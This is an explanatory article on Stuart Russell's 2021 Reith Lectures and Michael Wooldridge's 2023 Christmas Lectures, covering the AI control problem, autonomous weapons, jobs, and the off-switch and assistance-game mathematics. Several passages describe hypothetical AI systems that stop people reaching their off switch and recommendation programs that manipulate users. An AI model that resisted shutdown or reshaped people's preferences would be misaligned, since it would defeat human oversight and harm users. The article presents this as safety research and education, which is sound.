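# Broadcast public lectures on AI: the 2021 Reith Lectures, the 2023 Christmas Lectures and their successors

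## Broadcast public lectures and the problem of controlling AI

The Reith Lectures and the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures are annual British series in which a specialist explains a subject to the general public over several broadcasts. In December 2021, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the Reith Lectures on BBC radio, arguing to an adult audience that AI as people now design it could escape human control. In 2023, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge gave the Christmas Lectures on television. He used props to explain, mainly to teenagers, how AI works and which fears about it are well founded.

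### The Reith Lectures

John Reith, the BBC's first director-general, thought that radio should enrich the country's intellectual and cultural life. That idea is the root of public-service broadcasting, which has a duty to inform and educate the public as well as entertain it. The BBC began the lectures in 1948 and named them after him. That September, the New Zealand Listener's *The Reith Lectures* (1948) reported that the BBC planned for an acknowledged authority to do original research each year and present it in four to seven broadcasts. The BBC hoped the series would be the peak of its serious talks and grow into a national institution. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series, six half-hour talks on how to balance individual liberty against social cohesion.

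Reith lecturers took no questions for fifty years, until the military historian John Keegan spoke about war in 1998. *War, what is it good for?* (Swain, 1998) described the new arrangement, in which Keegan spoke to invited audiences at several venues around the country and took questions after each talk. Some of the audience received the text in advance so that their questions would be well informed and awkward. The lectures have kept a live audience since then. By 2021 they usually consisted of four programmes of about an hour, including questions, so listeners at home heard at least some objections along with the argument.

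The BBC picks the speaker. The controller of Radio 4 invited Ben Ansell, the political scientist who gave the 2023 series, according to Whitebloom in *Everything is political, says Professor Ben Ansell*. In 1992 there were no lectures because the BBC could not find anyone to give them. Most lecturers have been academics, as Reisz (2009) pointed out in *Listen & learn*, but they have never had to be cautious, and a scientist who uses the lectures to warn about his own field is well within the tradition. Reisz recalled that the ecologist Frank Fraser Darling warned in 1969 of a greenhouse effect that would melt the polar ice caps, and that Ali Mazrui caused outrage ten years later by arguing that African states should have nuclear weapons.

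The series had covered thinking machines before. Leon Bagrit lectured on automation in 1964, and the philosopher John Searle on minds and brains in 1984. But Russell was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he directs. He spoke in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle, and the journalist Anita Anand chaired the lectures. Radio 4 also ran a companion series in which Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry explored the same themes.

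### The Christmas Lectures

The Royal Institution, a scientific society in London, has given lectures for young people at Christmas since 1825. According to Katy Duncan's *200 years of the Christmas Lectures*, a history published by the Institution, the managers had the idea, and John Millington gave the first series because the physicist and chemist Michael Faraday said he was too busy. The Institution's publicity nevertheless usually credits Faraday with starting the lectures. Millington's series ran to 22 lectures, 15 in the Christmas holiday and the rest at Easter. Faraday gave his first series in 1827 and his nineteenth in 1860. He cut the length to about six lectures and centred them on demonstrations. In his most famous series, he used a burning candle to explain much of the chemistry and physics of his day.

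The BBC showed a short preview of one Christmas Lecture in 1936, in the first months of its television service, and the series has been on television every year since 1966. Other channels carried it from 2000 to 2009, and it returned to the BBC in 2010, on the smaller channel BBC Four. That year the Royal Institution, which was more than £2 million in debt, reduced the number of lectures from five to three.

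The Christmas Lectures are still a series of three. The lecturer records them in front of a live audience in mid-December, and they are broadcast on consecutive days over the holiday, according to UWE Bristol's *Academics work with Royal Institution to broaden appeal of flagship science series*. The University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* gives the target age as 11 to 17, though families watch together and plenty of adults watch alone. Researchers at UWE Bristol, whose science communication unit evaluated the series, heard from adult viewers who found it pitched too young. Some science enthusiasts wondered whether the producers were confusing the needs of a live lecture with those of a television programme.

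In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in the 1990s, Caroline Van den Brul, then an executive producer of science programmes at the BBC, wrote that the Royal Institution chose the Christmas lecturer in consultation with the BBC, after several stages that included an audition on camera. The details may well have changed since, but the audition suggests that the Christmas Lectures require a speaker who is good on camera, which the Reith Lectures, as radio broadcasts, do not.

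The difference between radio and television matters more for AI than for most subjects. A television lecturer can train a simple program in front of the audience and let them watch it improve, but could not in 2023 demonstrate a machine more intelligent than everyone in the room, because none existed. Lecturers have to discuss such machines through step-by-step argument, which suits an hour of radio quite well. But radio listeners cannot see present systems at work, so they have to take the lecturer's word for what those systems can do.

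### Stuart Russell and Michael Wooldridge

Russell was born in Portsmouth in 1962, studied at Oxford and Stanford, and is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's most widely used textbooks. He has also advised the United Nations on arms control, according to his publisher's author page, Penguin Random House's *Stuart Russell*, and military uses of AI were among the themes of his lectures. In 2016 he led the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how to build AI that stays under human control. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) set out for general readers the position he took in his BBC lectures two years later. He argued that AI research had taken a wrong turning, and he was criticising a field that many of its researchers had learned from his textbook.

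Wooldridge, born in Wakefield in 1966, took his first degree at Wolverhampton Polytechnic and spent twelve years as a professor at Liverpool before moving to Oxford in 2012. He works on multi-agent systems, which Hertford College, his Oxford college, describes as the design of programs, called agents, that pursue goals or preferences delegated by a user and may have to deal with other agents in the process. His research is therefore about what happens when people delegate goals to machines, as much as Russell's is. He has also written a good deal for non-specialists, including a Ladybird Expert book on AI, and in 2025 the Royal Society gave him its Faraday Prize for his work with the public, as the University of Oxford's *Michael Wooldridge Receives Faraday Prize from Royal Society* reports.

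At the time of his Christmas Lectures, Wooldridge was also a director at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Russell had given his first Reith Lecture at the institute, in the British Library, according to a writer for Prospect who was in the audience.

### What the control problem is

Many AI systems pursue an objective that people have written down, and people are bad at specifying objectives. Suppose a family buys a smart heating controller and tells it only to minimise the bill. The controller leaves the heating off all winter. The family then adds a condition that the hall thermostat must read 19 degrees. Now the controller heats only the hall, and the pipes in the loft freeze. The controller isn't faulty. The family left out most of what it cared about, because people rarely think to mention things like the pipes until something goes wrong with them.

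With a heating controller this is a nuisance, and someone notices and switches it off. The *control problem* is the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves, and it begins when switching the machine off is no longer a reliable remedy. A far more capable system with the same objective, able to spend money, send messages and predict what its owners will do, would find cheaper and stranger ways to lower the bill. It could also work out that the family, after switching it off, would turn up the radiators and run up a larger bill. Stopping the family from reaching the switch would then help the system meet its objective, which gives it a reason to do so even without malice or any wish to survive.

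The worry depends on two premises, that machines of that ability will arrive and that their builders will give them rigid objectives of this kind and enough freedom to act on them. Sceptics usually dispute one of these premises rather than the logic.

*General-purpose AI* means AI that can quickly learn to do well at the full range of tasks people can do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its breadth matters because a narrow system, such as a chess program, can beat every human player without posing a control problem. The chess program has no information about switches, money or owners. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of control over humanity's future. In the second case, everyone could survive but never again have a say in what happens. Most of the harm that AI does today, such as unfair decisions by biased software, is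 not existential in this sense, and people who work on AI have long disagreed about how much attention each kind of harm deserves.

### AI in public view in 2021 and 2023

When Russell gave his lectures, the last of which was broadcast on 22 December 2021, most people used AI without having much of a conversation with it. It chose their next video, translated web pages and set kitchen timers by voice command. Those who followed the news knew that AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text and can write fluent prose, already existed. The American company OpenAI had offered one, GPT-3, to software developers since 2020, but few people outside the technology world had tried it. In *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives*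 (2021), a notice from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, Russell complained that AI was "ubiquitous in the media" but that there were few chances to explain it properly.

OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months later, letting anyone with a web browser question a language model directly. By the time of the Christmas Lectures it had around 100 million monthly users, according to the University of Oxford. In early November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. The United States, China, the European Union and others signed a declaration there, agreeing that the most capable AI models could do serious and even catastrophic harm.

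Wooldridge was on television less than two months after that. In the Royal Institution's *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* (2023), Tom Coveney, the BBC's head of science commissioning, said that hardly a day went by without another shocking headline about AI, and that separating the science from the fiction had become bewildering. According to the announcement, the lectures would unravel myths about AI and ask whether it might be a risk to humanity.

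So the two men had nearly opposite jobs. Russell had to persuade listeners to care about something most of them had never seen, while Wooldridge's viewers had seen it, had perhaps used it for homework, and had heard many claims about it that he wanted to sort out. This makes the two series hard to compare. Some of the difference in tone surely comes from a real disagreement between the lecturers, but the audience, the medium and the state of the technology also changed, and there is no clean way to separate their effects.

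### Judging a broadcast lecture

Russell's books and papers are the safest guide to what he thinks, but the broadcasts were shorter, adapted for listening and interrupted by questions. A reviewer's report of what he said on the night is second-hand. Russell's proposed remedy, machines that learn what people prefer and defer to them, has a mathematical theory behind it. Mathematics can settle whether the remedy works under stated assumptions, but not whether real machines and people fit those assumptions.

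Reviews record how a few attentive and mostly well-informed people took the lectures. Audience figures cover everyone, but they don't show who was paying attention. Letters and comments come only from people who felt moved to write. According to Reisz, a blind woman of 90 wrote to Onora O'Neill after O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust to say that the residents of her nursing home had held an informal seminar after every broadcast. Her letter is good evidence that a lecture can reach people far from any university, but a single letter can't show how often that happens.

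Finding out whether a lecture changes minds requires comparing people who heard it with similar people who did not, ideally assigned at random. When such an experiment used a short article or video clip, applying its result to four hours of radio involves some guesswork. Later events are a harder test of a lecture's claims, and a fairer one for some claims than for others. A forecast about jobs or weapons in the next few years can turn out wrong, but a few quiet years would neither refute Russell's warning about machines that nobody has yet built nor do much to support it.

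## What Stuart Russell argued in the 2021 Reith Lectures

Radio 4 broadcast Russell's four lectures, *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, on successive Wednesdays in December 2021. Reviews and the BBC's programme notes outline each lecture and quote a few of Russell's sentences. He explained his reasoning more fully in *Human Compatible*, two essays from spring 2022, and a podcast interview soon after the broadcasts, though some of that material may not have been in the lectures.

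### Lecture 1, London: machines with the wrong objective

The BBC recorded the first lecture at the Alan Turing Institute and broadcast it on 1 December. According to BBC Radio 4's programme notes, its title, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, comes from a remark by Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking, an earlier Reith Lecturer, that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. The New Statesman (2021) reported that Russell began with some history, including a 1956 television demonstration of a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, and a self-driving Mercedes that drove on the autobahn in 1987.

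The rest of his argument depends on a definition of intelligence. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traced it back to Aristotle, who observed that people take a goal for granted and deliberate about the easiest and best way of reaching it. Later thinkers added probability and then utility, a numerical measure of how much a person values each outcome. AI researchers adopted the result in the 1940s and 1950s, defining a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives.

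This definition covers a chess grandmaster and, in a very small way, a thermostat. It requires neither consciousness nor a good objective. Russell dismissed consciousness as irrelevant, according to World Socialism's short summary of the series, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*.

Russell argued that machines have no IQ. *The most profound change in human history*, an article for schools published by The Day, reported his example of search engines, which remember far better than people do but cannot plan, while other programs plan brilliantly and remember nothing. He therefore did not expect AI to match people on some particular day. In an essay, he argued that a machine as versatile as a person would already be far ahead of people at many things, because computers have so much more speed and memory.

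Russell calls AI built on this definition the *standard model*. People supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route-finding program, for example, minimises a quantity such as travel time, and a game-playing program gets a reward for winning. The model works very well for games because the rules of chess or Go state the whole objective. Outside games, people leave things out of the objective, as the family with the heating controller did.

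In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for what he thought he wanted, which was that everything he touched should turn to gold. Dionysus granted the wish to the letter, and Midas's food and drink turned to gold, along with his daughter in the best-known modern version. Dionysus later let him take the wish back. In the 2022 essay, Russell used the genie who grants three wishes, the third of which is always to undo the first two. But a machine clever enough to foresee the third wish could prevent it. According to Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), Russell said in London that putting the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine means that "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose".

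In one of the four lectures, Russell imagined asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, an example he repeated in his podcast interview for the World Economic Forum. The machine finds a catalytic reaction that does this very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate over several hours. If someone anticipates this and adds oxygen to the objective, the next solution poisons the fish. The objective then has to cover fish, and after that seaweed, and nobody knows how many more things it would need to include.

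Russell's present-day example was social media. The programs that choose what people see next aren't particularly intelligent, he said, yet they have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. Their designers set them to maximise clicks and assumed they would do so by learning what each user already liked. Instead, according to Russell, the programs learned to change users to make them more predictable, which made it easier to show them things they would click on. People with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable.

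In the interview, he explained how a program with no information about human minds could do this. The program represents a person only as a record of what it has shown them and whether they clicked. From a vast number of these records it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next item, and adjusts it to get the most clicks in the long run. Suppose it shows someone 100 items a day and they click on 10, which makes 3,650 clicks a year. Now suppose that two months of increasingly angry political videos halve their clicks during that time, but that they then click on 20 items a day for the other 305 days. The total is then 6,400. A program that maximises clicks over the year will learn to show the angry videos, although nobody asked for them and nothing in the program represents anger or politics.

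Russell admitted in the interview that the evidence that this has happened on real platforms is suggestive but not conclusive, and that the companies keep the decisive data to themselves. He and his colleagues had mathematical models in which the programs learn to manipulate people. The models make the mechanism credible, but they can't establish how much of the political polarisation of the 2010s it caused. He was willing to believe that the companies had not intended any of it, though he thought they were under a lot of pressure to leave alone an algorithm that earns billions.

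Russell introduced a problem about future machines with the example of social media, which most listeners used every day. He had taken much the same approach in *Human Compatible*, which, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) noted, builds up its ideas from Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars and discusses the far future only when it has to. The social media example extends easily to future machines because a program with a good model of human psychology would be better at changing people. With this objective, as he said in the interview, better AI produces a worse outcome.

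Alongside his warnings in the first lecture, Russell said that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. In the essay he estimated what that would be worth, taking "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States. Bringing everyone up to that level would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today ($674 trillion divided by 0.05), or $6.8 quadrillion if the change takes twenty years to phase in. With so much to gain, he thought, the momentum behind AI looked unstoppable, and the practical question was what happens if the researchers succeed.

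In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, but he did not say how. Russell argued that they would do so by pursuing fixed objectives that people had given them.

### Lecture 2, Manchester: weapons that choose their targets

The BBC recorded the second lecture on 3 November in the Whitworth Hall in Manchester and broadcast it on 8 December, according to Scott's *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*. Its subject, autonomous weapons, fits a little awkwardly into Russell's argument, because a weapon that kills the people its owner wants dead doesn't have the wrong objective, at least from the owner's point of view. It doesn't need general-purpose AI either, as APC, a network of groups that work on internet policy, pointed out in a comment on the series. But the lecture moved the series from programs that influence people to programs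 that decide whom to kill, and Russell argued that these already existed.

*Lethal autonomous weapons* find, select and attack human targets without human supervision. Russell told the audience, "You can buy them today" (Common Dreams, 2022), though many people think of them as a future nightmare from science fiction. An American deputy defence secretary had once assured him that there was no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the computer network that becomes conscious and turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell thought this was irrelevant, because a weapon doesn't need to be conscious to select a target.

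Russell compared lethal autonomous weapons with chess programs in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. A chess program's programmer does not choose its moves, and the board soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before. Similarly, whoever launches an autonomous weapon does not know what its camera will detect, and so does not know whom it will attack.

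Russell wanted a narrower ban than his critics sometimes suppose. In 2023 he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that his Reith Lecture had not been about the general morality of defence research (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that if your taxes pay someone to die in your defence, refusing to help protect them is hardly a moral position. In his essay he also excluded drones with human pilots, systems that shoot down missiles, and AI that helps to detect a surprise attack.

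Russell wrote that all the parts of an autonomous weapon existed by 2015. Hobbyists flew quadcopters, self-driving cars carried software that could track moving people, and armies had small weapons that a drone could carry. The weapon is in one respect easier to build than a self-driving car, which must make almost no mistakes. A weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, because the army can send three. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 per cent.

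His main example on air was the Kargu, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. Its maker, owned by the Turkish government, had advertised it as capable of "anti-personnel autonomous hits", with face recognition to select the targets. Russell also cited a 2021 United Nations report that Kargus had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The company has since changed its website to stress that a person stays in control, and in May 2023 Turkey's ambassador told a meeting in Geneva that the drone had never been autonomous. Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisement, which is good evidence of what the maker claimed but weaker evidence of what the drone could do or how it was used in Libya.

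The drones then on sale were also larger and more expensive than the ones Russell feared most, as some members of a discussion group objected in *AI in Warfare*, a write-up by Day (2022). He had depicted those smaller drones in *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film from 2017 that he mentioned in the lecture. In the film, a chief executive presents a tiny drone to an adoring audience in the style of a Silicon Valley product launch. The drone recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull, and the audience applauds. In the other storyline, unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students.

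Russell made *Slaughterbots* with the effects company Space Digital, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, paid for it. He wanted to replace the Terminator in the public's mind, because articles about autonomous weapons nearly always carried a picture of one. Stills from the film began to appear instead, and many of his colleagues in AI thought the film's product launch was real. When he showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. According to World Socialism's summary of the lecture, a Turkish firm built one three weeks later. Russell's essay dates that weapon, the Kargu, to earlier in 2017, before the ambassador spoke.

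Governments that oppose a ban argue that autonomous weapons would spare civilians, and that fewer soldiers would die if robots fought robots. Russell replied in the essay that countries could then settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. Wars end, he argued, when death and destruction become unbearable for one side or both, a point Day's group also quoted from the lecture. The claim about civilians is more serious, because a machine might one day distinguish a fighter from a bystander better than a frightened soldier does. Russell accepted that this was possible, but the argument assumes that armies will use the new weapons as they use drones now. If more people use them, more often and for other purposes, civilian deaths could rise even though each weapon is more accurate.

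Russell had come to regret the campaigners' early emphasis on accidents, such as a robot shooting a child holding a toy gun, because better software would answer that objection. His own main objection was to autonomous weapons' capacity for mass killing, which grows as the weapons improve. A lethal quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carry three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Since none of them needs an operator, a handful of people could launch them all at once. Like a nuclear weapon, the swarm could kill a million people, but it would leave the buildings standing and could target only the men of a city or the members of one ethnic group. An attacker could also start with ten deaths and work up to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. The BBC's programme notes, *AI in warfare*, mention the belief that such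 weapons could kill on a scale not seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Russell based his case for a treaty on how cheap the weapons would be. He doubted that moral arguments would sway the governments that matter most, so he appealed to their self-interest. In the 1960s, American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would give anyone a cheap means of mass killing. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, decided that they would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969. Russell thought the great powers should reason the same way about small autonomous weapons, which would spread like rifles.

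Russell told the Lords committee that a treaty could not stop the software from spreading, so it should ban the physical weapon. Inspectors could find a factory making millions of armed drones. A terrorist group could still convert a few civilian drones in a workshop, but human pilots would work better for so few. The treaty could also require a physical gap between a drone's computer and its firing circuit, so that governments could not make piloted drones autonomous by changing the software.

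In the lecture, according to World Socialism, Russell was optimistic about a complete ban on autonomous weapons. He cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, land mines and blinding lasers. He was gloomier in the essay. Thirty countries had declared support for a treaty, but the United States and Russia were blocking any discussion of a binding one, and he considered a compromise that would ban only the smallest weapons. An 1868 declaration banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and it still roughly holds. A similar limit would rule out swarms but let the great powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell thought this better than nothing, though it would mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

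Audience members who spoke after the Manchester lecture included an air commodore from the Ministry of Defence and the head of the AI laboratory at the government's defence research agency.

### Lecture 3, Edinburgh: work and redistribution

The third lecture, which the BBC recorded at Edinburgh University and broadcast on 15 December, was about the worry that machines will take people's jobs. According to BBC Radio 4's programme notes, *AI in the economy*, economists' forecasts ranged from happy cooperation between people and AI to a world in which most people have no place in the economy.

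In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment", in which machines replace workers faster than the workers can find other work. Many economists have dismissed the idea. They argue that when a machine does a job more cheaply, people have money left over to spend on other things, which somebody has to make or do. Russell accepted that this happens but disputed that it must always happen. According to World Socialism's summary, he used a paintbrush to explain why.

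*Human Compatible* begins the paintbrush argument by supposing that the only brushes are one hair wide. Painting a house would take thousands of years of labour, which nobody could pay for, so there would be no house painters. With a brush a centimetre wide, the very rich could afford some painting, and a few painters would find work. At ten centimetres, ordinary households could afford it too, and the trade would employ thousands. Up to this point, each wider brush has created jobs. Rollers and spray guns, which do the work of a brush about a metre wide, make painting cheaper still, but there are only so many walls, and the number of painters begins to fall. When one person can manage a hundred painting robots, hardly any painters are left.

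So an economist who studies a trade while its employment is rising will find that technology creates jobs, and one who studies it after the peak will find the opposite. The analogy doesn't show which side of the peak a given trade is on. It also covers one trade at a time, while the economists' answer was about the whole economy, where redundant painters might become gardeners.

Russell responded to that answer in the interview with a different thought experiment. Suppose technology gave everyone on Earth a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. Hardly anyone would keep a job, because the twins could do the gardening as well. The extra spending creates work for people only while people can do something better or more cheaply than machines. In the lecture, he expected general-purpose AI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment".

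Much of the disruption could come earlier. In the interview Russell described warehouses where robots already carried the shelves to a worker, who stood in one place and picked out the goods. He estimated that three or four million people had that job, and said a robot that could pick up any object would replace them almost at once because everything around them was already automated. Self-driving taxis might cost a quarter as much as ordinary ones and threaten the jobs of some 25 million drivers. He argued that retraining everyone as data scientists would not help, since the world does not need 2.5 billion of them.

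Russell thought people would keep an advantage in work that depends on knowing what it is like to be human, such as knowing how it feels to hit your thumb with a hammer. But society pays badly for much of this work. Parents might give a babysitter $5 an hour and food from the fridge, while a surgeon who mends a broken leg earns a thousand times as much. Russell argued that the surgeon can draw on generations of medical research, whereas research on how to improve another person's life has been far less thorough. Building that knowledge, and an education system to teach it, would take decades, so he wanted to start soon. In the meantime, wealth flows to the rich, and he told the Edinburgh audience, "I don't know any near-term solution other than redistribution."

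### How near Russell thought general-purpose AI was

Russell said most experts thought general-purpose AI could plausibly arrive within the next few decades. Prospect reported that he conceded in London that it was a long way off, and APC reported that he called it "prudent" to prepare anyway. In the interview he gave the experts' median estimate as about 2045 and said he was a little more conservative, because he thought the problem was harder than people realised.

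His reasons are in *If We Succeed*. He thought it too optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough. The language models of the time had processed thousands of times more text than any person could read, yet their output was still often parrot-like. He thought that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, for instance in making decisions over long periods and in building new knowledge on old, and that their timing was hard to predict. He liked the answer John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave in 1977. McCarthy wanted 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and guessed that it would take between five and 500 years.

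Russell saw no fundamental obstacle to general-purpose AI, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform a human brain. The case for preparing largely holds even though the timing is uncertain. If nobody can say whether it will take five years or 500, waiting until it is obviously close could mean starting too late, especially if the remedy involves rebuilding much of the field.

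### Lecture 4, Newcastle: machines that don't know what people want

Russell presented his remedy in the last lecture, which the BBC recorded at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle and broadcast on 22 December. According to World Socialism, the European Union had asked him whether it could turn Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into real law, and he had replied that they were illogical and unworkable. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

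The trouble, as Russell explained in the interview, is that Asimov's laws ignore uncertainty. A self-driving car that obeyed the first law would never leave the garage, because nobody can guarantee that another driver won't hit it. A useful car has to weigh a small risk of injury against the benefit of the journey, and an absolute prohibition leaves no room for that. Asimov's robots also consult their laws as they go along. Russell meant his own principles for the people who design the machines, as a description of the problem that the machine's software should solve. In plain words they are:

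1. The machine's only purpose is to give people what they prefer, as far as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer.
3. The machine learns what people prefer from what they do.

Russell used "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of all possible futures, including everything the person cares about. Nobody could write such a ranking down, and people don't even know all of their own preferences. Russell, for example, had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he could not say whether he wanted a future with durian in it.

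The machine's uncertainty about what people want is the main safeguard, because it gives the machine a reason to ask before acting. Russell's example in the interview was a person who goes to fetch someone a coffee in an expensive Paris hotel, finds that it costs 13 euros and comes back to ask whether to buy it there or next door. A machine with the fixed objective of fetching coffee would have no reason to come back, but one that was unsure how much the other person minded about money would, because the answer might change what it ought to do. Likewise, the ocean machine would ask before using up the oxygen, even without an instruction about oxygen, if it had enough doubt to treat a large change to the world as something people might object to.

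The off switch is the extreme case. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people away from the switch. A machine that is uncertain about what people want can treat a person's move towards the switch as evidence that it is about to do something the person doesn't want. Because its purpose is to satisfy that person's preferences, it then has a reason to let them switch it off. Russell and his colleagues have proved results of this kind mathematically, under certain assumptions.

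According to the programme notes for BBC Radio 4's *AI: A Future for Humans*, Russell suggested that people already act on uncertainty about what others want, through menus, market research and democracy. Presumably he meant that cooks would not need menus, and governments would not need elections, if they already knew what everyone wanted.

Learning people's preferences from their behaviour is difficult because people often act against those preferences. For example, a machine that assumed people always act rationally would conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. In the essay Russell listed several more difficulties, including what a machine should do when it affects many people who want different things.

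In the interview, Russell acknowledged that a machine can satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. This is roughly what he had accused social media's recommendation programs of doing when he introduced the subject in London. Forbidding the machine to change anyone's preferences won't work, because even reading a newspaper changes them. Users don't complain either, because someone whom an algorithm has turned into an extremist thinks the new opinions are right and the old ones were a mistake. Russell called this probably the hardest problem for his approach and asked moral philosophers for help.

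Even if Russell's design works, people still have to use it. He told the Newcastle audience that companies would have a strong financial interest in following his principles, since a disaster would bring bad publicity and large payouts. But companies also gain by being first to market, so he wanted codes of conduct as well. APC found this part of the series relatively optimistic, particularly his expectation that governments would cooperate because they all stood to gain. In the essay, he was less hopeful about people who want to do harm. A would-be world ruler might leave out the safeguards and destroy the world by mistake, and the fight against malicious software gave Russell little reason to think anyone could prevent this.

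The programme notes say that Russell ended with the consequences of success for humanity. The University of Surrey's *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems* mentions one of his examples, machines that look after children. In the essay and the interview he discussed "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story by E. M. Forster in which people depend on a machine for everything and forget how it works. Every generation so far has had to teach the next one how to run civilisation, because books can't run it. Russell put the total effort at about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. If machines take over, people lose the main reason to go on learning. Well-designed machines might hold back so that people stayed capable. But effort is tiring, he wrote, and people may well choose to build machines that help slightly too much for that.

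## The mathematics behind Russell's proposal, and its limits

In his fourth lecture, Russell claimed that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. The claim comes from two papers he wrote with colleagues at Berkeley in 2016, which model the idea as a game with exact rules so that anyone can check when it works and when it fails. Russell's group and other researchers have since found many cases where it works and many where it fails.

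### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what Russell now calls an *assistance game*. The players are a person and a machine, and both get the same reward. That reward depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows.

The full definition also includes a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. The reward in each round depends on the state, both actions and a quantity θ (theta), which represents the person's preferences. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At the start, θ is chosen at random. The person sees it, but the machine has only a prior, which gives the probability of each possible θ. The machine updates these probabilities as the person acts.

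Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that Russell helped to develop, also infers what people want from what they do. A robot using it could learn from someone's morning behaviour that coffee is very desirable and then want coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the person. In an assistance game, the robot's reward is the person's reward, so it learns to fetch the person coffee. The older technique also assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there, which isn't true when they are trying to teach it.

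In the paper's example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot concludes that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better by teaching, and the robot does better by treating her choice as a lesson, although the rules don't include teaching or learning.

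### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single decision. A machine has one action available but doesn't know the action's value to a person. It can act at once without consulting the person, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It can also defer to the person by announcing the action and waiting for them to allow it or switch the machine off.

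Suppose a household robot could throw out a heap of old papers. The probability is 0.6 that its owner wants them gone, which would make the action worth +10, and 0.4 that she wants to keep them, which would make it worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to the owner and she makes no mistakes, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone.

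Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the numbers, deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The gain is either the benefit the machine would lose by switching itself off (here 6) or the harm it would risk by acting (here 4), whichever is smaller. In the example it is therefore 4, the difference between 6 and 2.

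The robot waits only because it is uncertain and the owner's decision is evidence about what she wants. As Russell noted in *If We Succeed*, a machine that can learn nothing more about its objective may as well replace all the possibilities with their average. A robot in that position would work out an average of +2 and throw out the papers. If the switch worked at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than both acting and switching off.

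Real owners make mistakes, so suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then earns 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) from good actions she allows and loses 0.4 × 10 × *e* on bad ones she allows by mistake. The total is 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4.

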